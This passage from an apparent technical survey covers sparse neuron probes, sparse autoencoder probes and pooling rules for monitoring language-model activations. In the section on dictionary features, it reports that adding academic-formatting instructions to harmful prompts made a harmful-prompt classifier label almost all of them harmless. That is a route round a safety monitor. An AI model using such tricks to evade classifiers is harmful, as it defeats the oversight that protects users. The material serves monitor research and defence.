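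The comparison was part of the study that established k-sparse probing as a way to examine language models. It covered over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features ranged from parts of speech and programming languages to whether a person named in the text was still alive.

For compound words such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best single neurons in a layer with the 50 best of many random mixtures of neurons. The single neurons were better predictors. We would not expect this if the neuron axes were arbitrary, so the result supports searching among neurons.

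The compound words were also a test of superposition. The data for each one had 2,000 texts that ended in the phrase, 4,000 that ended in the first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended in the second word preceded by a different one. No single neuron was dedicated to "social security", but the sum of three neurons singled it out.

Summing works well here because the model never has to handle two phrases at once. A text can't end in both "social security" and "prime factors", for example. If each of three neurons responds to 1% of all phrases, independently of the others, only one phrase in a million will activate all three. The sum also has to exceed what one or two neurons can produce alone, since some other phrases activate a single neuron more strongly than "social security" does.

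The French neuron came from a probe with k = 1 on activations averaged over whole passages. Averaging can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so the researchers then recorded the neuron's activation on every token. They found similar neurons for other contexts, including one in the 1-billion-parameter model that responds to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

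Such neurons seem to matter less in larger models, since zeroing a French neuron harmed the largest model far less than the smallest. Zeroing single neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation also had little effect on the models' answers about these facts. Other neurons may have held the same information, or the models may have computed the facts earlier.

Larger models tended to represent features in fewer neurons, but the number for parts of speech changed little with size. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, so a probe for capitals needs more neurons in the larger model.

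Some features weren't sparse. The researchers looked for a neuron that responds to false statements, but sparse probes did badly. Performance kept rising until k reached about 1,024, where accuracy was 90%. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected unexpected words rather than falsehood.

### When the neuron and the label differ

A probe with k = 1 can score poorly because the neuron's feature is broader or narrower than the label. Precision and recall help distinguish the two cases. If a neuron responds to all 400 passive verbs in a text and to 600 other words, its recall is 100% and its precision is 40%, which suggests a broader feature. If it responds to 400 of 1,000 verbs and to nothing else, its recall is 40% and its precision is 100%, which suggests a narrower one.

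In the largest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with high recall and low precision for passive verbs, because it also responded to neighbouring prepositions and some past participles. Another neuron had high precision and low recall for verbs in general, because it responded to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones. Low precision can also mean that a neuron is polysemantic. All the neurons for compound words had higher recall than precision.

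These measures are only as informative as the negative examples. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers, but in the full text, less than half of its activations were on titles and the rest were on section headings.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a million tokens of text include 2,000 from titles and 3,000 from section headings, and the neuron responds to all 5,000 and no others. A researcher builds a test set from the 2,000 title tokens and 8,000 random other tokens. Only about 24 of the random tokens will come from headings, so precision is 2,000 / 2,024, or 99%, and F1 is 0.99. In the full text, precision is 40%. The researcher can expose the problem by including many headings among the negatives, or by counting what the neuron responds to in ordinary text.

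Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same problem on a larger scale. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block using a few active features at a time. On 113 probing tasks, neurons matched or outperformed the transcoder features in every model. On 1,500 two-word phrases, the selected neurons had an average AUC of 0.988. But the passage that activated each neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase, while the top passage for the transcoder features contained it in 75.6% of cases.

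A high score from a single neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron responds only to that feature. Proving this would be very difficult, because a second feature that also activates the neuron might appear only once in many millions of tokens.

Still, there is good evidence that many neurons have a fairly clear meaning, at least when strongly active. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent in meaning as those of a transcoder feature. Over the full range of activations, neurons were noticeably less consistent. A high threshold may therefore turn a polysemantic neuron into a usable detector.

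Depth seems to matter too. In late layers, transcoder features that closely matched a single neuron accounted for about half or more of all feature activations in most of the models tested. Their share was much lower in early layers. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the weights in roughly the first quarter of layers have the pattern expected from superposition. Arora and colleagues also provide evidence from interventions. They found small groups of neurons that represent the state a city is in, and could change the model's answer about the state's capital by altering those neurons.

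### Why three neurons can beat one

If a probe does badly with k = 1 and well with k = 3, superposition is only one possible explanation. The label might be a union of narrower features, as when a probe for athletes uses separate neurons for baseball, football and hockey players. Or the label might require several properties at once. To recognise a living female footballer, a probe could add up the activations of neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. Each neuron would be a poor detector alone, though none would be polysemantic.

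A neuron might instead carry no signal and only cancel noise in the others, as in the example at the start of this section.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons are active together on positive examples. If the label is a union, usually only one is active at a time. If it is a superposition or a combination, all of them are, so this test can't distinguish the two. Looking at what else activates each neuron helps.

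| Explanation | Activity on positive examples | Other inputs that activate each neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Superposition | All the neurons together | Many unrelated things |
| Union of narrower features | Usually one neuron | Few, if the neuron is specific |
| Combination of properties | All the neurons together | Things that share one property |
| Noise cancellation | One or more neurons no more active than on negatives | Whatever causes the noise |

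Real neurons rarely fit the table neatly. The neurons for types of athlete responded to almost any word connected with their sport, and the one for hockey players seemed to respond to Canada. A model can also build a feature over several layers, which a probe on a single layer would miss.

### Neurons for detecting AI-written text

Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, used sparse selection to look for neurons in BERT that distinguish human writing from the output of six language models. BERT is an older and much smaller language model, and they did not train it further. For each of the six generators, they used 7,500 texts, half of them written by people.

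Their "neurons" are residual-stream coordinates, unlike those in the rest of this section. BERT adds a special token to the start of each text, and they used that token's 768 coordinates after each of the 12 layers, or 9,216 in total. There is less reason to expect each residual-stream coordinate to have a meaning.

The researchers selected coordinates with an L1 probe in 15 runs, using three random seeds on each of five data splits. Between 45 and 62 coordinates, depending on the generator, appeared in at least 12 of the 15 runs. A probe on these stable coordinates alone was right 86.5% to 97.2% of the time, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for a probe on all 9,216 coordinates. When the researchers left a whole family of generators out of selection and training, probes on 91 to 125 coordinates still reached 76% to 94% accuracy on that family.

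To measure stability, they divided the number of coordinates that both of two runs selected by the number that at least one selected. This ratio, the Jaccard index, averaged 0.67 to 0.76, compared with about 0.004 expected by chance. But the runs were far from independent, since any two shared roughly three-quarters or more of their training texts.

Even when one method consistently chooses the same coordinates, another can choose largely different ones. Blicharz and Grunwald found this when they ranked coordinates by their individual AUC instead. For texts by GPT-2, the two methods chose 85 and 86 coordinates, with only about 15 in common.

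The study then tested the selected coordinates with activation patching. The researchers replaced the values of these coordinates in a human-written text with those from an AI-written text of the same genre, and checked whether this changed the answer of the probe on all 9,216 coordinates. It did for 1.1% to 8.2% of the texts, 10 to 16 times as often as with random sets of the same size. Patching values from human-written texts into AI-written ones changed 0.7% to 5.7% of the answers, 7 to 12 times as many as with random sets.

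In one example, replacing 62 coordinates raised the probe's estimate that a news article was AI-written from 0.7% to 65%. But more than nine in ten texts kept their label, because the remaining coordinates usually outweighed the replaced ones. The paper's conclusion that the selected coordinates are "sufficient" to drive the probe's predictions is therefore too strong. Setting these coordinates to their averages had even less effect, lowering accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points for five generators and by 1.1 points for the sixth, Cohere.

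The patching shows which coordinates influence the probe, but not whether BERT itself uses them for anything. The researchers edited stored activations just before the probe used them and did not run BERT again. In a running model, a change in layer 1 would alter all the later layers, but here those layers stayed the same.

### Ranking quality and classifier quality

Researchers often judge a ranking of neurons by the accuracy of a probe on the top k. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) object in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that high accuracy doesn't show the neurons were well chosen, because the classifier may do well with almost any neurons.

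They separated the two by pairing each ranking with each classifier. The classifiers predicted grammatical properties, such as tense or gender, from a multilingual version of BERT. One classifier was linear, and the other assumed that each coordinate follows a normal distribution. They also tried random rankings and reversed rankings, which put the supposedly worst neurons first.

In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, the proper rankings did best, the random one came next and the reversed ones came last, as expected. In the others, one classifier using neurons from a random or even a reversed ranking could beat the other classifier using the neurons its own method ranked highest. The normal-distribution classifier often won because it was better at memorising which words had which label. It failed where the coordinates did not follow a normal distribution,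 and the linear classifier won there.

With small sets, the linear classifier did better on neurons that the other method had chosen than on those from its own ranking.

Gurnee and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fitting the same kind of probe to the neurons from every method, so any difference in score comes from how the neurons were selected. They argue that optimal search solves the rest, because if no other set of k neurons has a lower loss, a poor result can't come from a bad ranking. The argument is sound, but their search covered only 50 neurons, so it doesn't extend to the full layer. The search also guarantees the lowest loss only on the training data, and with few examples, a set may achieve that by chance.

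Antverg and Belinkov also object that a model may not use the neurons that best let a probe predict a label, and optimal selection doesn't address this. When they altered neurons in the running model, those with the largest mean differences usually had the strongest effect on the property, although ranking by mean difference had mostly done worse than the other rankings in the probing tests. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour may therefore prefer this simplest method even where it gives a slightly worse probe.

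Even an optimal set of neurons may not be the only good one. *H-Neurons* (2025) used L1 logistic regression to pick out a small set of neurons associated with hallucination, meaning false statements by the model. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the analysis and confirmed that such neurons predict hallucinations well and that suppressing them changes accuracy more than suppressing random neurons. But L1 had picked representatives from groups of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected on all three question-answering datasets.

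*NeuroActiSep* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing selected neurons with random ones from the same layers. On one set of trivia questions, the selected neurons did better for every model and every number of neurons tested. The advantage was clearest with very few neurons, and a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal.

A k-sparse probe can show that k neurons are enough to predict a label, but not that only those neurons carry the information. Researchers can look for redundant neurons by removing the selected ones and searching again, though each new search is another opportunity to find a match by chance.

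## Probes on sparse autoencoder features

Sparse selection works best when each unit responds to one thing, but most neurons respond to several. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides a different set of units. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction's strength in the combination is called a latent. If training goes well, one latent might respond to French and another to legal language, and a probe can use a few latents as it would use a few neurons.

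Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Less than a year later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

### Encoding and decoding an activation

The encoder turns an activation h into latents z, and the decoder turns the latents back into an approximation of h:

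z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each row of the matrix W_enc is the direction along which the encoder measures h to compute one latent, and each column of W_dec is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The constants b_enc and b_dec are learned too. Training needs no labels. It minimises

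loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty, applied here to the latents and not to the weights of a probe.

An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation has coordinates, but only a few latents are above zero for any one token. The average number above zero per token is called the SAE's L0. L0 is separate from k, the number of latents a probe may use.

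The pentagon from the first section, with its five features in two dimensions, shows how this deals with interference. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, measuring the activation along the five directions gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so features 2 and 5 seem to be weakly present. An encoder with these five directions as its rows and a bias of −0.31 outputs 0.69, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which removes the interference but also shrinks feature 1 from 1 to 0.69.

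Newer SAEs avoid the shrinkage. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE sets all values below a learned threshold to zero. In the pentagon, either could output 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0.

### Why latents looked like good inputs

With ReLU or JumpReLU, each latent is a linear detector with a threshold, so a probe on one latent makes the same decisions as some linear probe on the raw activation. If labels were plentiful and accurate, there would be little reason to expect the latent probe to do better than one trained on raw activations. Researchers hoped latents would help when labels are scarce or unreliable. The SAE has already learned its directions from a large amount of unlabelled text, so the probe only has to learn from the labels which few latents matter. A probe limited to those latents should also be less likely to fit chance patterns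 in the training set.

Researchers were also attracted to the interpretability of probes on latents. They can describe a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, and language models can now write these descriptions automatically. A probe on 16 latents then comes with 16 descriptions of what it responds to.

The drawback is that the reconstruction is never perfect. A probe on the latents cannot use information that the encoder has lost.

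### The probing procedure

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, provide the most thorough test of these hopes. They trained their SAE probes in three steps:

1. Pass the activation of each text's last token through the SAE's encoder.
2. Rank the latents by the difference between their class means, and keep the top k.
3. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those k latents, and choose the strength of the penalty on validation data.

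The second step has the same blind spot as it does with neurons: it discards latents that only cancel noise.

The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and JumpReLU SAEs that Google had published for it. In a preliminary comparison, the number of latents in the SAE barely mattered, but a higher L0 and a larger k both made better probes. The researchers therefore took the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths (about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents) and trained probes with k = 16 and k = 128.

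### A quiver of arrows

The 113 datasets all have yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The texts are between 5 and 1,024 tokens long.

Kantamneni and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations: logistic regression with an L2 penalty; logistic regression on the leading principal components; nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training examples; XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees; and a small neural network. Each kind had ten candidate settings.

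If researchers try dozens of SAE probes and compare whichever does best on the test data with the best baseline, the SAE probe may win by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues instead started with a "quiver" of methods, picked the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and then measured its AUC on test data. They did this once with the five baselines alone and once with the SAE probes added, and the difference in test AUC is what the SAE probes contribute. The difference can be negative, because an SAE probe that beats the baselines on the validation data may do worse than them on the test data.

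| Condition | Range tested | Effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Slightly lower AUC when added to the quiver |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain when added |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives | No meaningful gain when added |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Worse on average than logistic regression |
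| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data do not resemble the test data, so a practitioner could not use the validation data to choose a method. The researchers instead compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression.

The selection rule chose an SAE probe from the quiver for 14 of the 113 datasets under standard conditions and for up to 40 in the harder conditions. It therefore did not simply exclude SAE probes, but the ones it chose did no better on the test data.

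Adding several SAE probes at once gives them more chances to look good on the validation data by luck, which could lower the average, as the researchers acknowledge. However, SAE probes also did worse when the researchers compared the best one directly with the best baseline. The main results held on Llama 3.1 8B with TopK SAEs, although SAE probes helped noticeably on a few datasets there.

The imbalance test is narrower than its name suggests. In its most imbalanced setting, 5% of the examples were positive, whereas a monitor for cyberattacks may have to detect one harmful request among thousands.

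There was little evidence that better SAEs would change these results. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, probes on eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 did slightly better on newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### The latent for "living room"

For the distribution-shift experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues translated some test texts into another language, changed people's names in others, and used harder versions of two standard language benchmarks. They then investigated why SAE probes performed poorly.

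One dataset is for classifying English sentences by whether they contain the phrase "living room". A single latent from the 131,000-latent SAE separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.99, and its automatically generated description was about living rooms and parlours. When the test sentences were in French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The researchers then translated the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

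All the training sentences were in English, so they could not show whether a latent represented the English phrase or the room itself. A human who read the description would not have noticed the problem either.

The researchers also tested whether the SAE probes had picked up irrelevant latents. For three datasets, they took the eight latents with the largest class differences and had OpenAI's o1 rank them by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on altered texts by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering dataset, but pruning did not help on the third dataset, about politicians. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the main cause of those losses.

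o1's ranking was unreliable. For "living room", it ranked a latent for laboratory equipment last, but that latent had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences (0.648).

Other descriptions were wrong or incomplete. The latent that best identified places in Italy, with an AUC of 0.989, was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, supposedly for mathematical notation, separated three categories of news articles with AUCs of about 0.99. The researchers attribute this to the length of the texts.

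### Finding faults in datasets

A probe on sparse autoencoder features that is no more accurate than an ordinary probe could still be useful if its latents reveal problems in the data. Kantamneni and colleagues found two examples, but an ordinary probe also revealed the problem each time.

The first dataset contains texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One latent distinguished them with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. Because the probe used the last token, it could do well without any information about writing style. To see whether a raw-activation probe would have exposed this, the researchers ran their logistic regression over more than 2.5 million tokens of general text. Most of the tokens with the highest average scores were punctuation.

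The second dataset, CoLA, is a widely used collection of sentences that people have labelled as grammatical or not. A latent that responds to ungrammatical text fired on many sentences labelled as grammatical, and those sentences did look ungrammatical. One was "An example of these substances be tobacco". Three language models then classified 1,000 CoLA sentences, and their majority vote differed from the label for 25% of them. People who rechecked CoLA for its original paper had disagreed with 13% of the labels, so some of the 25% probably reflects mistakes by the models.

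Logistic regression on raw activations also flagged clearly ungrammatical sentences that were mislabelled as grammatical, including the one about tobacco. The latent's one advantage was that it agreed with the models' vote far more often than logistic regression did on the sentences where the vote contradicted CoLA. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the latent must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled ones.

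SAE latents still save work here, because websites such as Neuronpedia already list descriptions and example texts for many of them. To get examples for a raw-activation probe, researchers first have to run it over a large body of text. An SAE probe can also expose several faults at once, because each latent has its own examples.

### Max pooling and stronger baselines

Some earlier work had reported better results for latents. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. For each latent, they used its highest value anywhere in the prompt (max pooling) rather than relying on the last token. On synthetic prompts, the latents did about as well as raw activations or slightly better. On prompts written by people, raw activations did slightly better.

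Latents had the clearest advantage on a test set of synthetic prompts that had been translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. The AUC was 0.96 for latents and 0.90 for raw activations. This is the opposite of the "living room" result. The tasks differ, since a harmful topic can be recognised from many cues and a phrase from only one. The SAE had also been trained on extra biology text. Bricken and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results shared at a lab meeting.

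Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline had been too weak. Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled the raw activations as well as the latents, taking the highest value of each residual-stream coordinate. Max pooling suits latents, which are zero most of the time and rise when something specific appears, but the highest value of a single residual-stream coordinate carries little information about the text.

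To check this, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the comparison on 60 of their datasets, with k = 128. They also added a stronger baseline, an attention-pooled probe, which learns how much weight to give each token's raw activations.

| Tokens used by the SAE probe | Tokens used by the baseline | Datasets where the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens, with max pooling | Last token | 19.6% |
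| The better of the two on validation data | Last token or attention pooling, chosen the same way | 8.7% |

More than half of max pooling's apparent advantage therefore came from comparing a probe that could use the whole text with one that could use only the last token. The remaining 8.7% is higher than 2.2%, so pooled latents may be the better choice for a few tasks. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of classifier.

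Their work also contains the best argument for using latents as a diagnostic tool. One latent that the classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italics. In the synthetic training data, such instructions came mostly with harmless prompts. The researchers added three versions of formatting instructions to each of 300 harmful prompts, and the classifier labelled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless. The classifier on raw activations made the same mistake, so the latent had revealed a weakness in both.

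For comparison, they also looked for weaknesses by inspecting the raw coordinates with the largest weights. This led them to try polite phrases such as "Thanks so much for your help!", which didn't fool either classifier very often. Raw coordinates are again a weak baseline. Running the whole raw-activation probe over a large body of text, as Kantamneni and colleagues did later, might have exposed the formatting problem too.

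### Using all the latents at once

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, report a more consistent advantage. They studied three Gemma 2 models on tasks such as detecting toxic text and attempts to get around a model's safety training. Their method differs from the one above in nearly every step. They summed each latent's activations over all tokens, set the total to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and fitted a logistic regression to all the latents, which numbered between 16,000 and 131,000.

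These classifiers reached F1 scores above 0.8 and usually did better than a probe on the last token's raw activation or a classifier based on word counts. They detected toxic text in several languages with an F1 of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations. Classifiers trained on English and tested on other languages scored 15% to 20% lower than those trained on the test language.

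When Gallifant and colleagues kept only the 10 to 50 latents with the largest class differences in the same experiment, F1 fell to between 0.75 and 0.80, below the score for raw activations. But the small selections did better than the full set in another of their comparisons, which averaged over many combinations of training and test language. Whether a few latents are enough seems to depend on the task and on how one averages the results.

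The earlier objection also applies to this baseline, which used only the last token while the latents covered the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues replaced latents with zeros and ones in their own pooled experiment, which made the probes worse. But they used each latent's highest value instead of the sum and kept 128 latents instead of all of them, so this was not an exact replication.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) examine this disagreement in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies. They point out that both studies pooled latents over tokens, so pooling alone cannot explain why the results differ. Kantamneni and colleagues showed in their own study that the choice of baseline matters. But to show that the baseline accounts for the whole difference between the two studies, someone would have to repeat the comparison with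 the same model, data, method of selecting latents and classifier, which none of the surveyed studies had done.

The survey recommends starting with a well-tuned supervised probe for anyone who already knows what they want to detect. It describes the case for an SAE as stronger when people want to explore a model without a fixed question or use the same latents for many questions.

### A test with known features

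Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to tell why latents fall short. The SAE may have learned the wrong directions, or the model may not represent the features as directions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) removed this uncertainty by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Each feature is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and about 34 are present at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and others can occur only if a more general feature is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

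They then trained several kinds of SAE on 200 million of these activations and matched each latent to the true feature with the most similar direction. A latent counted as detecting its feature whenever its value was above zero. The best SAE design had a mean F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes on the activations, one for each of the 4,096 most common features, had a mean F1 of 0.974.

Some gap between the two methods is to be expected, because the logistic probes had labels for every feature and the SAEs had none. The test also used one latent at a time, so it did not cover probes that combine 16 or 128 latents. It does rule out the explanation that SAEs fail only because real features are not linear. Every feature in the test was linear by construction, and the SAEs still missed many of a feature's occurrences or responded when it was absent.

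Changing the L0 did not solve this. SAEs with a higher L0 had better recall but worse precision, so a detector built on a single latent loses one or the other. A probe on many latents can combine several imprecise ones, which may be why Kantamneni and colleagues got better probes from SAEs with a high L0.

The SAEs had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than features. When an SAE has fewer latents than features, it can lower its reconstruction error by mixing features that often occur together into one latent, so reconstruction error can be a poor measure of how good the latents are. The matching pursuit SAE reconstructed the activations best but was among the worst at detecting the true features.

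The artificial data lack any property of real activations that nobody thought to include. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also had to guess how many features to use and how strongly to correlate them, since nobody knows these numbers for real models.

### New combinations of features

Even when every feature is linear, a linear probe can fail on combinations of features that were missing from its training data. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart:

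f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

At most two are present at a time, with strengths α between 0 and 1, and the probe should report whether α₁ is above 0.5. In the training data, feature 1 occurs with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never occur together. The score

s = h₁ + 0.58h₂

then equals α₁ for the first pair and −α₃ for the second, so a threshold of 0.5 gives no errors. When features 1 and 3 do occur together, the same score equals α₁ − α₃. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe now catches only 25% of the cases where α₁ is above 0.5.

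The activation still contains the information, because only one pair of features with positive strengths can produce it, but finding that pair takes a nonlinear method. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) makes this its central argument, distinguishing features that a model represents linearly from features that a linear probe can recover. For a million features with 100 present at a time, the paper estimates that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000, though constant factors could change both estimates considerably. Many language models have a few thousand dimensions, which is between the two.

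In simulations with known features, SAE latents had no consistent advantage over raw activations when the test data contained new combinations, even though an SAE is nonlinear and could in principle avoid the problem. The researchers then replaced parts of the SAE to find out why.

An SAE's encoder computes the latents in a single step, whereas sparse coding searches for the best combination of directions separately for each activation. With the true directions, sparse coding labelled about 97% of the new combinations correctly, even with 10,000 features. But it did barely better than the SAE's own encoder when it used the directions the SAE had learned. The main fault was therefore in the SAE's dictionary, whose directions differed substantially from the true ones.

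Sparse coding can also learn its own dictionary. With up to 500 features, this method beat the linear probe on new combinations, with up to 92% accuracy against 83%. With thousands of features, it too learned poor directions, and the linear probe was better again.

The differences between the methods are small on real text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared them on eight classification datasets using activations from Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding with a learned dictionary, 95.6% for raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. On a small Pythia model, the SAE and raw activations both reached 92.2%, and sparse coding reached 92.4%. None of these datasets holds out particular combinations of features, so the results do not show whether sparse coding solves the problem in real language models.

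### Massive activations and misleading scores

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how much of the variance in the activations it explains. Delisle and Tan show that massive activations can make this score almost meaningless. In Qwen 2.5 7B, nearly all the variance lies along one direction, so an SAE scores well if it reconstructs that direction accurately. Their SAE explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in all other directions, which probably hold most of the information about the text.

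The dominant direction also distorts rankings of latents by importance, measured by how much worse the model predicts text when a latent is removed. An SAE can build this direction from many different sets of latents, and each training run produces a different set. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in a second SAE trained on the same data with another random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

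As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

The remedy made little difference to probes. With 20 latents, average accuracy on four text-classification datasets changed by less than one percentage point in every model. The two Gemma 2 models tested, including the one Kantamneni and colleagues used in their main experiments, hardly had the problem. Massive activations are therefore unlikely to explain why SAE probes performed poorly.

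One could also train an SAE to keep the information that linear probes need. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two SAEs with the same reconstruction error and the same L0 can differ in which labels a linear probe can still predict from their reconstructions. He added a loss term that penalises changes in these predictions. On GPT-2, this reduced those changes by about 11% without making the reconstruction worse. Those probes use the full reconstructed activation, however, and probes restricted to a few latents did not improve in a test on a Pythia model.

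## Combining token scores when only a few tokens matter

A monitor usually has to reach one verdict on a whole text. If a linear probe gives token j the score

sⱼ = w·hⱼ + b

then a pooling rule combines the scores s₁ to sₙ of a text with n tokens into a single score S. One can also pool the activations first and score the result. For averages the order makes no difference, because the mean of the scores is the score of the mean activation. For a maximum it matters a great deal. Scoring the tokens first also lets researchers colour each token by its score, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does with heat maps.

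### Pooling rules and how they fail

The simplest rule uses only the last token:

S = sₙ

This can work because attention moves information forward through the text. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that each activation already contains context from earlier tokens, though compressed and filtered. The rule fails if the model did not carry the evidence to the end. For example, an invented name in the second paragraph may leave little trace in the activation at the final full stop.

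Mean pooling counts every token equally:

S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Mean pooling suits questions about how much of a text concerns some topic. When Hazenoot and colleagues mixed on-topic and off-topic sentences into artificial paragraphs, a probe's mean-pooled score tracked the number of on-topic sentences better than a rival method did. When only a few tokens carry the signal, averaging in the other tokens dilutes it.

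Max pooling takes the highest score:

S = max sⱼ, over all tokens j

Taking the maximum token score avoids dilution, but one unusually high score is enough to cause a false alarm, and a longer text has more chances to produce one. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) therefore combines the maximum of each coordinate with its 5th and 95th percentiles over the tokens, which helps to distinguish an isolated peak from a lasting pattern. The maximum is still needed because the 95th percentile can miss a signal that appears in fewer than 5% of the tokens.

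Top-k pooling averages the k highest scores. It equals max pooling at k = 1 and mean pooling at k = n, and it works badly if k is far from the number of signal tokens, which is usually unknown. Log-sum-exp pooling makes a similar compromise without a cut-off:

S = (1/β) log[(exp(βs₁) + … + exp(βsₙ)) / n]

For β near zero this is close to the mean, and for large β it approaches the maximum.

Two further rules make use of the order of the tokens. An exponential moving average gives recent tokens more weight, and the text's score is the highest value that the average reaches:

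eⱼ = αsⱼ + (1 − α)eⱼ₋₁, S = max eⱼ

With α = 0.5, the value that Kramár and colleagues use, it suppresses independent noise only as well as a plain average of three tokens would. The maximum of rolling means uses a window of w tokens instead:

S = max over t of (sₜ₋w₊₁ + … + sₜ) / w

Here the window length can be wrong for the signal.

The remaining rules learn which tokens to use. An attention probe has a query vector q, which determines how much each token counts, and a value vector v, which determines what it counts for:

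aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / (exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·hₙ))

S = a₁(v·h₁) + … + aₙ(v·hₙ)

The weights aⱼ come from a softmax and add up to 1, so long texts dilute the signal here too. Suppose q·h is 2 higher for ten signal tokens than for all the others. Each signal token then gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of any other token. In a text of 100 tokens, the ten together get 45% of the weight. In a text of 10,000 tokens they get 0.7%, and the gap would have to grow from 2 to 6.7 to bring their share back to 45%.

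MultiMax, which Kramár and colleagues designed after softmax weighting had done badly on long inputs, takes a separate maximum for each of H learned vectors, called heads:

S = max v₁·yⱼ + max v₂·yⱼ + … + max v_H·yⱼ

Each maximum is over all tokens, and yⱼ is the activation transformed by a small neural network. A signal token keeps its full influence however long the text is, and different heads' maximums can come from different tokens. Any head's maximum can also come from a noise token, so harmless texts still tend to score higher as they get longer.

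Researchers have tried many other rules for combining token scores. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing them, defines 19, including averages over only the tokens in named entities or subject-verb-object triples.

### Ten signal tokens among 10,000

Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens whose scores are independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that harmful content raises the scores of ten adjacent tokens by 2. The table shows approximately how well several rules separate such texts from texts with only noise.

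| Pooling rule | Signal | Noise | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Almost never in the last token | Standard deviation of 1 | 0.50 |
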